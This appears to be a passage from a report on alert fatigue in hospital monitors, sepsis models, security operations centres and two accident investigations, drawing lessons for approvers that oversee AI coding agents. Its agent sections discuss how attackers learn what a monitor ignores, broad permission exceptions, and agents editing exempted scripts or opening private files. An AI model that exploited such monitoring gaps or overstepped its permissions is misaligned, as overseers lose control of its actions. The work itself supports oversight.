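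Unlike a looser limit, a delay lets the monitor collect more evidence before it sounds an alarm. But it also makes alarms later and misses any brief event that matters. One type of alarm signals poor blood supply to the heart, a diagnosis that requires a change lasting at least a minute. In Drew and colleagues' data, 91% of these alarms were shorter than that, so a one-minute delay would have removed most of them while missing little of importance.

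For ventricular tachycardia, a 10-second delay would have removed 85% of the 168 true alarms and kept all 12 life-threatening ones. A 30-second delay would also have kept those 12, but each would have sounded half a minute into a cardiac arrest. Drew and colleagues rejected the longer delay as too extreme.

#### Changing the limits

Widening an alarm limit only moves the threshold. In a randomised trial published in 1997, Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman set oxygen monitors in a recovery room to sound below either the standard 90% or 85%. The lower limit reduced alarms by 61%, but 6% of patients then had truly low oxygen for more than a minute, compared with 2% at the standard limit. The earlier alarm probably prompted staff to act before a small drop became prolonged. Checking only whether the monitor eventually sounded would not have revealed this harm.

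In the same trial's data, a 15-second delay at the standard limit would have removed about as many alarms, but it would also have been slower to reveal sudden, severe drops.

Setting limits for each patient can work better than changing them for everyone. One patient in Drew and colleagues' study had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate averaging 130 to 135, while the alarm limit was 130. The monitor raised more than 30,000 alarms over six days, about 211 an hour. A limit of 150 would have made the monitor less sensitive, but the alarms at 130 gave nurses no new information. Drew and colleagues suggest that monitors should propose such changes and offer to restore the old limit once treatment has slowed the heart. Otherwise, a patient who recovers and then relapses will have a limit that suits neither condition.

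Dandoy and colleagues (2014) combined several of these methods on a children's ward. Staff reviewed each child's alarm limits daily, replaced electrodes, added delays and stopped monitoring children who no longer needed it. Alarms fell from 180 to 40 per patient per day. Nobody can tell how much each change contributed, and they carry different risks. Replacing an electrode improves the signal, but taking a child off the monitor means that no alarm will sound even in a real emergency.

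### Which studies counted emergencies

Paine and colleagues found eight studies of ways to reduce alarms, published up to April 2015. Five of them measured safety in some form.

| Change | Effect on alarms | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Lower oxygen limit (randomised) | 61% fewer | Low oxygen for over a minute in 6% of patients instead of 2% |
| Disposable wires (randomised) | 29% fewer lost-signal alarms | No adverse outcomes reported |
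| Oxygen monitors for every patient, with wide limits and delays | 4 per patient per day; no earlier count | Rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges |
| New priorities and wider limits on a cardiac unit | 89% fewer audible alarms | No increase in adverse events |
| Combined programme on a children's ward | From 180 to 40 per patient per day | No missed sudden deteriorations |
| New priorities and wider limits on another unit | 43% fewer | Not measured |
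| Daily electrode changes | 46% fewer per bed per day | Not measured |
| Pagers with delays | Downward trend | Not measured |

The only randomised trial of a looser limit found that it harmed patients. Some of the other studies offer weak reassurance, because emergencies are rare. In Drew and colleagues' five units, 17 patients had an arrest in a month. If units like these compared the month before an alarm change with the month after, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the number of such patients more than doubled, to about 37. If they compared a full year before with a full year after, the number would still have to rise by about 30% for the same chance of detection. A single ward that reports no increase in emergencies could easily have missed a serious one.

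The study with the best outcomes also involved the largest change in monitoring. Taenzer and colleagues (2010) put oxygen monitors on every patient on a ward, including many who would previously have had none, and chose wide limits and delays to keep the alarms manageable. Rescues and transfers to intensive care both fell, probably because staff noticed deterioration they would otherwise have missed. This is good evidence for monitoring more patients with few alarms, but it does not show that reducing the alarms from an existing monitor is safe.

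Some researchers measure something between alarm counts and patient outcomes, such as how staff respond. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) reports that intensive care nurses dealt effectively with 47% of alarms after receiving a manual on them, up from 39% before. This percentage is more informative than a count of alarms because it shows whether anyone investigated, but it does not show how many patients were harmed.

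Evidence beyond these trials also supports reducing alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors and found mainly negative effects in 30, including extra work and interruptions. In some hospitals, staff deliberately disabled the alarms. Making a monitor less sensitive may therefore protect patients better if it keeps staff from turning it off.

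### Repeated reminders in primary care

Electronic records interrupt doctors too, with reminders about overdue tests and warnings about drug interactions. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York responded to about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. They wanted to separate two explanations of alert fatigue: overload, in which people receive more alerts than they can sort through, and desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as people get used to it.

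Overload fitted the data better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning reminders about the same patient in the same year. But when Ancker and colleagues followed six newly launched reminders, acceptance did not decline over time. If that result holds elsewhere, sending fewer alerts will help more than changing how they look.

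A low acceptance rate doesn't prove that clinicians were careless, because a doctor who declined a test for a good reason in March will probably decline it again in June, and both refusals lower the rate. Ancker and colleagues could not check whether each alert was appropriate. They show that repeats are a promising target for reduction, because more than a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders were repeats, and the earlier answer was already in the record.

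The drug alerts had almost no effect on what clinicians did. A typical clinician received nearly 1,000 a year, and clinicians as a group accepted fewer than 1%. Some refusals may have been mistakes, but clinicians refused so many alerts that nobody could find the mistakes without reading the cases.

### A sepsis model that alerted often and missed cases

A monitor can alert often without being cautious. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it independently in 2021 and found that it alerted often but missed most cases.

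Other hospitals had mixed results. One standard measure is the chance that a model scores a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), this ranged from 47%, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 83% in outside tests of the original model. No threshold can make a model at the bottom of that range useful. A hospital that raised the threshold would get fewer alerts but miss even more patients with sepsis.

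In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can train on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions at four US health systems, with each version's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Depending on the health system, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the original version had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% of those flagged by the new one. The new version therefore raised roughly half as many false alerts for each case it caught. Because both versions caught the same share of cases, this is much stronger evidence of improvement than a fall in alerts alone.

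The new version still misses many patients. It gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, and Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time, who made up 10% to 30% of cases at the four systems. Counting them as misses raises the miss rate from 40% to between 46% and 58%. The harm is probably smaller than one might infer from these rates, because the study's definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so many doctors must already have suspected an infection.

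The results also depended on how the researchers counted alerts. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes. If every score above the threshold raised an alert, staff would have to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours. Silencing repeats for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version at a Boston-area hospital group without showing its scores to clinicians. At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 19% of patients without sepsis. About one in nine flagged patients had sepsis. The model was much worse at ranking patients when the analysis used only scores from before a doctor first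 ordered a lactate test, a common step when sepsis is suspected. Some of its apparent accuracy may therefore depend on signs that a doctor is already worried.

Neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### What carries over to AI agents

The hospital methods that gave staff better evidence are the most applicable to AI agents. A coding agent's monitor can combine duplicate alerts, keep track of questions the user has already answered, and show what a command would affect. A prompt that contains only a request to run a script is about as helpful as a text message that contains only the word "monitor". Companies could also copy hospitals' rules on who may change a limit or turn off an alarm, and make exceptions expire when the project that needed them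 ends.

Local testing matters for agents too. One health system needed a threshold score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases and another needed 37, although both had trained the model on their own patients. A company that uses an approver's default threshold should expect error rates that differ from the developer's. The company could run a new approver silently before relying on it, as Dutta and colleagues did with the sepsis model. It could also compare the old and new approvers on the same actions, as Wong and colleagues compared the model's two versions on the same patients.

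A hospital alarm can wait a few seconds to see whether a problem persists, because a patient whose heart has stopped can still be saved ten seconds later. An agent can delete a folder in less than a second, so an alert that waits in this way will come too late. Unlike an illness, though, an agent's command can be paused until the monitor has finished checking it, so the delay should come before the action.

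Nurses may also notice an emergency that the monitor misses, because they visit patients, read charts and talk to families. A developer who has left an agent to work alone has fewer chances to catch a miss. An attacker, unlike an illness, can learn what an approver ignores and design an action that the approver will miss. Even a hospital trial that found a looser alarm limit harmless would therefore provide little evidence about such attacks.

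Hospitals have a good excuse for their weak evidence on missed emergencies, because they cannot stop a patient's heart to test an alarm or treat the same patient twice under different settings. Developers of AI agents can run equivalent tests without hurting anyone, by planting commands that the oversight should catch and by replaying the same actions under different settings. They therefore have much less excuse for reporting only how far interruptions fell than hospitals had for counting only alarms.

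## Security operations centres: how alerts are tuned and what analysts report

Teams that defend computer networks face a problem more like overseeing AI agents than the one hospitals face. Most of the activity they watch is harmless, attackers try to avoid setting off their alerts, and they can use their logs to test a new rule on an old attack. They also adjust their alerts constantly, usually to reduce their number.

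### From event to incident

A security operations centre (SOC) works from logged events, such as a login, a download or the creation of a user account. Detection rules raise an alert when events match a pattern that suggests an attack. An analyst then triages the alert, which means deciding whether it needs investigation. If the investigation confirms a problem, the team declares an incident and may block a connection or disable an account.

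*Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) describes a common way of dividing this work. Tier 1 analysts check incoming alerts and pass on any that exceed their skills or responsibilities. Tier 2 analysts determine which systems the attacker has reached and decide what to do. A failure at any step can let an attack continue, as in 2013, when the retailer Target's main SOC took no action on an alert.

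The volume of alerts makes triage hard. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) draws on 115 million network alerts that one SOC logged over four years, or about 79,000 a day. Even a few rules can produce too many alerts. In a company network studied in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026), six rules from a single detection tool raised 15,060 alerts in a week.

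### Tuning one rule

Suppose a company's SOC has a rule that raises an alert whenever an employee logs in from a city they have not logged in from before. The rule raises 3,000 alerts in three months. Before changing anything, the analysts measure its precision by investigating every alert fully, instead of relying on how they closed it at the time. Six alerts came from intruders with stolen passwords, so the precision is 0.2%.

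Next they sort the harmless alerts by cause. Half of the 3,000 alerts come from the company's remote-access service, which routes some employees through a data centre in Frankfurt. Business trips cause 750, and mobile networks whose addresses point to the wrong city cause 450. The other 294 harmless alerts have various causes.

A one-line exception for all logins from Frankfurt would remove 1,500 alerts, but it would also hide any intruder who rented a server there. A narrower exception skips the alert only if the login comes from the remote-access service's own addresses, on a company-issued laptop, and the employee has confirmed it with a second device. This removes 1,440 alerts and leaves about five a week, which is a small burden compared with the risk of exempting a whole city.

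The analysts can reduce the alerts further by raising the threshold, for instance by ignoring cities within 1,000 kilometres of the employee's last login. They can also combine signals, requiring both a new city and a device the employee has never used. They replay the three months of logs under each version of the rule.

| Version of the rule | Alerts | Intruders caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
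| Original | 3,000 | 6 | 0.2% |
| Narrow exception | 1,560 | 6 | 0.4% |
| Narrow exception, distant cities only | 660 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Narrow exception, new devices only | 130 | 5 | 3.8% |

The distance limit misses two intruders who happened to be nearby. Requiring a new device before alerting removes far more false alerts and misses only one intruder, who had stolen an employee's laptop. This rule works better because most travellers, unlike most intruders, carry a familiar device.

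Real data also suggest that unusual events are poor evidence on their own. Uetz and colleagues tested several ways of ranking alerts on eight datasets, and ranking them by the rarity of their type did not do significantly better than chance. One of the best guides was the number of different rules the same user or machine had triggered within a short time.

Requiring a new device avoids 1,429 more false alerts than the narrow exception alone, but misses one more intruder. If each alert takes five minutes to check, that saves 119 hours, or about three weeks of an analyst's work. An unnoticed intruder could easily do more damage than that work would cost, so the company should not simply discard the other alerts. It could text the employee to ask whether the login was theirs, which would probably have exposed the laptop thief and taken almost none of the analysts' time.

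The replay covers only six incidents, and a rule that missed 39% of such intruders would still have a one-in-twenty chance of catching all six. None of the six intruders used Frankfurt, so the replay also gives the same result for the narrow exception and the broad one. To see the difference, the analysts would have to rent a server in Frankfurt and try to log in themselves.

Finally, the exception needs an owner and an expiry date, perhaps 90 days away. If the company changes its remote-access supplier, somebody else may later rent the old addresses, which the exception would still cover. Analysts often do not hear about such changes. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) quotes an analyst whose team investigated a flood of unusual traffic before learning that someone had installed a new security tool. The networking team at the next desks had not known either. If nobody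 renews an exception, its alerts return, which is annoying but much safer than leaving a forgotten exception in place.

Permission rules for agents need the same care. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" is a broad exception. Allowing one named test script in one project is much narrower, but the agent may be able to edit that script, so the exception should lapse if the file changes after a person has read it.

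### What analysts mean by a false positive

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven SOCs, most of them in Britain and in the security industry. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools frequently raised false positives and 2 disagreed. Five agreed that their tools frequently missed attacks, 6 disagreed and 9 were undecided. Greater uncertainty about missed attacks is to be expected, because analysts see every false alert but may never learn that an attack was missed.

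One lead analyst told the researchers, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". When the researchers asked interviewees what they meant by "false positive", the answers covered two different things. One is a false alarm, where nothing relevant to security has happened. The other is what one interviewee called a benign trigger, where the rule has correctly detected what it was written to detect, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for what was detected. For example, a rule may report an outdated and vulnerable version of Java that a company has knowingly kept.

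Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the supposed false positives were benign triggers. They base this on what a few experienced people said, not on a count of alerts, so "most" is not a measured proportion. Their finding does show that a high false-positive rate need not mean the detector is inaccurate. They want vendors and researchers to report benign triggers separately from false positives.

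The boundary is not always clear. One interviewee's customer sold a piece of furniture that the interviewee took to be a drop table, a table with a folding side. Every sale set off an alert, because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data. The SOC could not turn off the rule, because the rule also detected real attacks. An exception could be limited to that exact product name in that one field of the order form.

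For agents, the two kinds of false positive need different remedies. If an approver blocks a command that merely prints the words "drop table", it has misclassified the command, and the developer needs a better detector. If it blocks the deletion of a database that turns out to be a disposable test copy, it has interpreted the command correctly but lacks a fact about the company, and the developer needs to tell it which databases are disposable. If the developer instead labels the deletion "harmless" and trains the approver to allow it, the approver may learn to allow the same command on a live database.

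Failed attacks need their own category, as the title of Yang and colleagues' paper suggests. An intruder who tries a password that no longer works does no damage, but the alert is neither false nor benign. Similarly, if an agent tries to open a colleague's private files but lacks permission, a reviewer should find out why it tried. Closing the case as a false positive because the attempt failed would remove a useful warning from the record.

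### How widespread the complaint is

Surveys generally find that false positives are a major problem for SOCs. The security company Rapid7 cites a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a training organisation, in which 73% of organisations named false positives as their top detection challenge. Surveys by vendors give more dramatic figures, but vendors have products to sell. Kohgadai (2025), in *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report*, describes Prophet Security's survey of nearly 300 security leaders and practitioners, who reported an average of 960 alerts a day and said that 40% of alerts were never investigated.

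Kokulu and colleagues found something different when they interviewed 18 SOC analysts and managers. Five were seriously concerned about large volumes of unfiltered alert data, but none considered false positives from automatic detection a major issue. The most common complaint was that they could not see enough of the network they had to protect. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a false positive, since an analyst who regards benign triggers as correct detections could be overwhelmed by them without complaining of false positives. The difference could also be due to chance, because the study included so few interviews.

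*Alert fatigue in security operations centres* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on the problem. According to a summary by Uetz and colleagues, it divides the remedies into automation, augmentation and collaboration. Automation includes ranking alerts and removing false ones. Augmentation helps analysts understand an alert, for example with explanations or charts. Collaboration lets people and models work together, as when a model learns from analysts' answers. Many of these remedies could make analysts' work easier without changing the number of alerts, so a SOC that measures progress only by that number will undervalue them.

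### When a SOC counts closed tickets

Managers often judge analysts by how many alerts they close and how fast. Alahmadi and colleagues cite fieldwork by Sundaramurthy and colleagues at three SOCs in educational institutions, which linked this kind of assessment to burnout. Kokulu and colleagues concluded from interviews that the number of incidents and the average response time are poor measures of a SOC's success, because incidents differ so much in severity. An analyst who spends a day uncovering a real intruder will look worse on both measures than one who closes 50 trivial alerts.

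Gwavava and Morin (2025), in *Mismatched SOCs*, examined whether performance measures matched the goals of one university's security operations centre (SOC). They asked its leaders what they wanted from analysts, had each analyst rated on those goals, and compared the ratings with measures such as the number of tickets handled and the time taken to resolve them. The analysts who scored best on these measures were not necessarily those rated highest on the goals. Gwavava and Morin think the measures give analysts an incentive to depart from the SOC's goals. That is plausible, but their comparison cannot show that the measures changed anyone's behaviour. Some analysts may have scored better because they received easier tickets.

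Incentives can also produce too many alerts. Some of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees worked for companies that monitor other organisations' networks. They described pressure to report anything suspicious to the customer, because a missed attack could make them look incompetent or lead to a fine. Reporting this way protects the analyst but leaves the customer to do the triage.

Even a count of correct decisions can mislead, because when most alerts are harmless, an analyst can score well by closing nearly all of them. To find out whether analysts can recognise an attack, a manager needs to test them on enough attacks and read their reasons for each decision.

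### Alert budgets

A SOC can also keep its rules unchanged and rank the alerts, so that analysts read the most suspicious ones first. *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector developed with the security team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to find emails that trick a particular employee into entering a password on a fake website. The laboratory had records of 370 million emails and fewer than ten known attacks, so wrongly flagging even 0.1% of emails would have produced 370,000 false alerts. The security team said it could easily handle ten alerts a day, and Ho and colleagues designed the detector around that number.

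The detector considers only emails in which someone has clicked a link. It describes each click by four numbers, two for how familiar the linked website is and two for how familiar the sender is. For an email from a colleague's account, for example, it counts how many employees have ever logged in from the city where the sender logged in, and how often the sender has logged in from there. A click's score is the number of other clicks that are no more suspicious on any of the four measures. If an employee regularly works from a town where no colleague lives, a click on a link in their email gets a low score because only one measure is unusual.

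Each night, the detector selects the 300 most suspicious clicks of the past month, an average of ten a day, divided among three types of attack. During the day, it raises an alert as soon as a new click is at least as suspicious as the least suspicious click selected for the same type. It works this way because ranking the clicks once a month would reveal attacks too late.

Ho and colleagues compared it with three standard methods for finding unusual data, using the same four measures and 19 attacks.

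| Method | Attacks found with ten alerts a day | Daily alerts needed to find 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' ranking | 17 | 10 |
| Kernel density estimation | 4 | 91 |
| Gaussian mixture model | 4 | 147 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3 | 2,455 |

The detector found 17 attacks, including two successful ones that the laboratory had not known about. It wrongly flagged only about 0.004% of emails. It raised seven alerts on a typical day, or roughly 500 for each attack found over the 1,232-day test. This low precision was tolerable because analysts could dismiss 98% of the alerts in about two seconds each, from the sender, subject line and link. One person could review a month's alerts in less than 15 minutes.

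The true detection rate is probably lower than 17 in 19. The list of attacks came from the laboratory's records and from alerts by earlier versions of the detector, so it leaves out any attack that appeared in neither. Ho and colleagues also did not test whether an analyst who had dismissed 500 alerts in a row would still recognise a real attack, and research on rare targets gives reason to doubt it.

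An alert budget fixes how many alerts analysts read, so a SOC gains nothing by deleting a useful rule. If the budget is ten, analysts still read ten alerts, and the next most suspicious ones replace those the rule would have raised. If the SOC's target is instead to halve the number of alerts, deleting the same rule counts as progress, and deleting every rule would meet the target.

However, a budget reflects how much time analysts have, and the eleventh alert may also be real. Ho and colleagues warn that several attacks on one day could hide one another, and suggest raising the budget when that happens. Analysts should keep reading until the expected harm from ignoring the next alert is too small to justify the time needed to check it. If they run out of time long before then, the SOC needs more analysts or a better ranking.

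Uetz and colleagues tested their alert ranking on eight sets of alerts. In one set, with 44 real alerts and 9,142 false ones, the top tenth of their ranking contained 43 of the real ones. Ranking by the severity level attached to each rule would put about 29 there. Seven of the eight sets came from test environments with simulated users, but the ranking also did well on the eighth, which came from a real company.

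The ranking performs this well partly because it uses events from the half hour after an alert as well as before it. When Uetz and colleagues limited it to earlier events, its average score fell by 17%. A company could use the full ranking to review agents' work afterwards, but an approver has to decide before knowing what the agent will do next. For approvals, the company could still use Ho and colleagues' method and interrupt a person only when an action is as suspicious as the worst of the past month.

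### Looking for what tuning has hidden

In a simulated attack, staff or an outside firm carry out the steps of a real one, and the SOC checks how much of the attack its defences detected. One of the attacks in Ho and colleagues' test was an exercise of this kind, in which an outside firm stole employees' passwords. Testers can also follow published plans that imitate known hacking groups. Uetz and colleagues based two of their sets on a plan that imitates APT29.

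An exercise like this is especially useful for finding where detection failed. The system may not have logged the event, an exception may have suppressed the alert, the ranking may have put it too low, or an analyst may have read it and closed it. Each failure needs a different repair. The testers should also try an attack from inside every exception, as in the Frankfurt example, because tuning has deliberately stopped the SOC from looking there. A company could test its agents' permission rules the same way, by checking what harm an agent could do using only the commands those rules exempt.

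Threat hunting means searching the logs for intruders that triggered no alert. Kokulu and colleagues describe it as work for the upper tiers in large organisations. Ho and colleagues found two previously unknown attacks through a new search of old records. Hunting is also a good argument for fewer alerts, since Alahmadi and colleagues point out that analysts could look for more sophisticated attacks in the time they spend on false positives. But the argument holds only if the SOC gives analysts the saved time for hunting.

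SOCs can also audit suppressed alerts by reading a sample and counting the total, provided that exceptions remove alerts from the analysts' queue without deleting the records. If the remote-access exception normally suppresses about 110 alerts a week and suddenly suppresses 1,000, the company should find out why before it reads any of them individually. Logs of the actions that an agent's permission rules exempt would allow the same checks.

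### AI systems that close alerts

Some SOCs now let software make the triage decision. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a team of AI agents for this work, describes an earlier system called AACT. AACT learns from how analysts handled past alerts, then closes new ones it classifies as harmless and escalates the critical ones. According to *CORTEX*, such systems have substantially reduced analysts' workload with low false-negative rates, but they can fail on attacks unlike those in their records.

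A system that imitates analysts will repeat their mistakes. If the developer measures its false-negative rate against the analysts' decisions, as OpenAI scored its approver against users' past approvals, those mistakes will count as successes. *CORTEX* cites an IBM report that puts the time to identify and contain a breach at 241 days, so a trial of a few months may also end before anyone discovers what the system missed.

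The rate of wrong closures can also look low because it is a share of all closures, and most alerts are false alarms. Suppose a system receives a million alerts in a year, of which 200 are real, and closes 900,000, including 40 of the real ones. Only 0.004% of its closures are wrong, but it has missed 20% of the attacks. A SOC considering such a system should ask what share of real attacks it misses.

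In a post on Security Boulevard (2024), the security specialist Anton Chuvakin asks whether readers would accept 10% more misses to remove 90% of their false positives. If 10% more misses means missing another tenth of all real attacks, the answer depends on how common attacks are. Where 100 of 10,000 alerts are real, the SOC avoids 891 false positives for each extra miss. Where only one in 10,000 is real, it avoids about 90,000. Chuvakin points out that a single new miss may be enough for an intruder to take over.

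Uetz and colleagues recommend comparing any expensive AI system with their simple ranking method, which can process 413 alerts a second on a desktop computer. A fair comparison would give analysts the same number of alerts to read from each system and count the attacks they found.

Once a system is in use, the SOC can exempt a random share of alerts from automatic closing and have analysts judge them without seeing the system's verdict. The verdict is hidden because people tend to defer to automation, a risk that *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* reviews. But like random review of an agent's allowed actions, these checks will find few misses. In the example above, exempting 1% of the alerts the system would have closed would give analysts 9,000 extra alerts to read a year, with about a two-in-three chance that none was a real attack. The SOC would learn more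 by simulating attacks and checking whether the system closes the alerts they set off.

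## Accident investigations where warnings had been cut back

A simulated attack can show what a monitor misses before anyone gets hurt, whereas accident investigators work back from a disaster to the decisions that came before it. In two well-documented cases, one of those decisions was to cut back a warning or an automatic response because of false alarms.

### Korean Air flight 801

On the night of 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill about three miles short of the airport on Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported its findings in *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000). The radio signal that guides pilots down at the correct angle was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps, staying above a set height at each one. The captain, who was tired, lost track of the plane's position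 and went below two of those heights too early.

Guam had a ground system for catching this mistake. It compared each aircraft's height with a safe minimum for that area. If a plane was too low, or soon would be, it alerted a controller, who could have the pilots warned. The system originally covered everything within 55 nautical miles of the airport's radar. In 1993, technicians at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed new software that blocked all alerts within 54 miles, leaving only a ring one mile wide, less than 4% of the original area.

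FAA representatives told the NTSB that cutting back the warnings was a temporary way to reduce nuisance ones. The Guam control facility proposed the change and the FAA's regional office approved it, but the FAA could not document the specific reasons. The FAA's web page about the accident, *Boeing 747-300*, refers to "reliability concerns".

The temporary measure was still in force at the time of the crash, two and a half years after the software went live. FAA inspectors noticed it in July 1995 but listed it as "informational", so nobody had to fix it. A 1996 software update kept the restriction, and inspectors did not mention it in their next report, in April 1997. An expiry date, like those security teams put on alert exceptions, would have forced someone to decide whether to renew it.

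The NTSB had already warned the FAA about such restrictions. In 1989 an airliner approaching Kansas City struck four cables in an area where the FAA had blocked low-altitude alerts to reduce false ones. The NTSB recommended keeping these areas as small as possible, and the FAA changed its guidance. The NTSB marked the matter closed in January 1994, the same month the FAA delivered the restricted software to Guam.

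#### What the alarm would have done

In a simulation with the original settings, the alarm sounded 64 seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that this was enough time for the approach controller to warn the tower, the tower to warn the crew, and the crew to climb away.

The times in the report support that conclusion. The alarm would have started while the approach controller was on the phone to another control centre, but that call ended eight seconds later. A climb begun 12 seconds before impact would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet. That left about 44 seconds for the warning to be passed from one controller to the other and on to the pilots.

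It is less certain that the controller would have reacted. He was still responsible for watching the flight on radar but was not doing so. A warning appeared on another of his displays six seconds before the crash and stayed there for at least 29 seconds, but he did not notice it. That warning made no sound, so his missing it is only weak evidence of how he would have responded to an audible alarm.

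The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to prepare for and fly the approach properly, and the other two crew members' failure to check him. It listed the FAA's blocking of the alarm as a contributing factor, along with fatigue and inadequate training.

#### What the restriction saved

The FAA restored the full system 17 days after the crash, after adjusting its settings to reduce false alerts. Controllers then had about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, the restriction had prevented about 16,000 alarms, or about 270 hours of work if each took a minute to check. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the restriction would lead to a crash like this one would mean an expected loss of about a quarter of a life, which is too much to risk to save 270 hours of work.

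This estimate assumes that controllers would still have responded to a real alarm after thousands of false ones. The study of US control centres by Wickens and colleagues gives some reason to think so, although it covered alerts about aircraft coming too close to each other. The original settings may also have produced far more than 18 false alarms a day. But the FAA could always have adjusted the settings, and it did so in under three weeks once it had to.

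### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

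| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent and holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, the car sounds its first alert and begins a plan to slow down gradually |
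| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at about 39 mph |

The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it never determined that the woman was crossing the road. It also had no rule for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. If a crash was still avoidable after that second, the car would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed. If not, it would only sound an alert and slow gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

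Uber made the decision itself. Its self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager at the time, and its head of operations filled that role without experience in safety management.

#### How much the delay mattered

By the time the software detected the danger, it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once under those limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. The limits mattered more than the delay, because they also restricted how quickly braking could increase. After the crash, Uber allowed braking to build up four times as fast. With that change and no delay, the car would have hit the woman at about 22 mph, with roughly a third of the energy of the actual impact.

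Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking might have prevented the crash. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, they avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the woman's movements and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Both systems were off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to the NTSB's final report, this was because Volvo's radars used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands from the two companies' systems. Only Uber's delay is therefore an example of cutting back a safeguard to avoid false alarms, although early news coverage also linked the disabling of Volvo's systems to false alarms. Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality*, for example, cited Uber as saying that emergency braking was disabled under computer control to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior".

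The NTSB accepted that a brief delay "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development. But it objected that Uber had combined the delay with a design that kept the car from braking hard when a crash was unavoidable, and had too few other safeguards.

#### The person who was supposed to step in

Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies in which its software limited its response. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

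About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB also cites research showing that people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when it seldom fails. A company takes a similar risk if it makes its approver for AI agents more lenient because a developer is supposed to be watching.

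Uber later removed the delay in stages and reported no increase in needless hard braking. That result is weaker than it sounds, because the cars were by then limited to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, after previously driving at up to 45 mph. Uber also changed its radars' frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on, and improved the way its software tracked pedestrians. In a simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before impact. Better detection improved safety far more than removing the delay alone could have.

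### California's count of takeovers

Self-driving test cars also had an interruption score. For years, California required companies to report disengagements, in which a test car stops driving itself and the human driver takes over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2026) reported in February that test cars had covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025.

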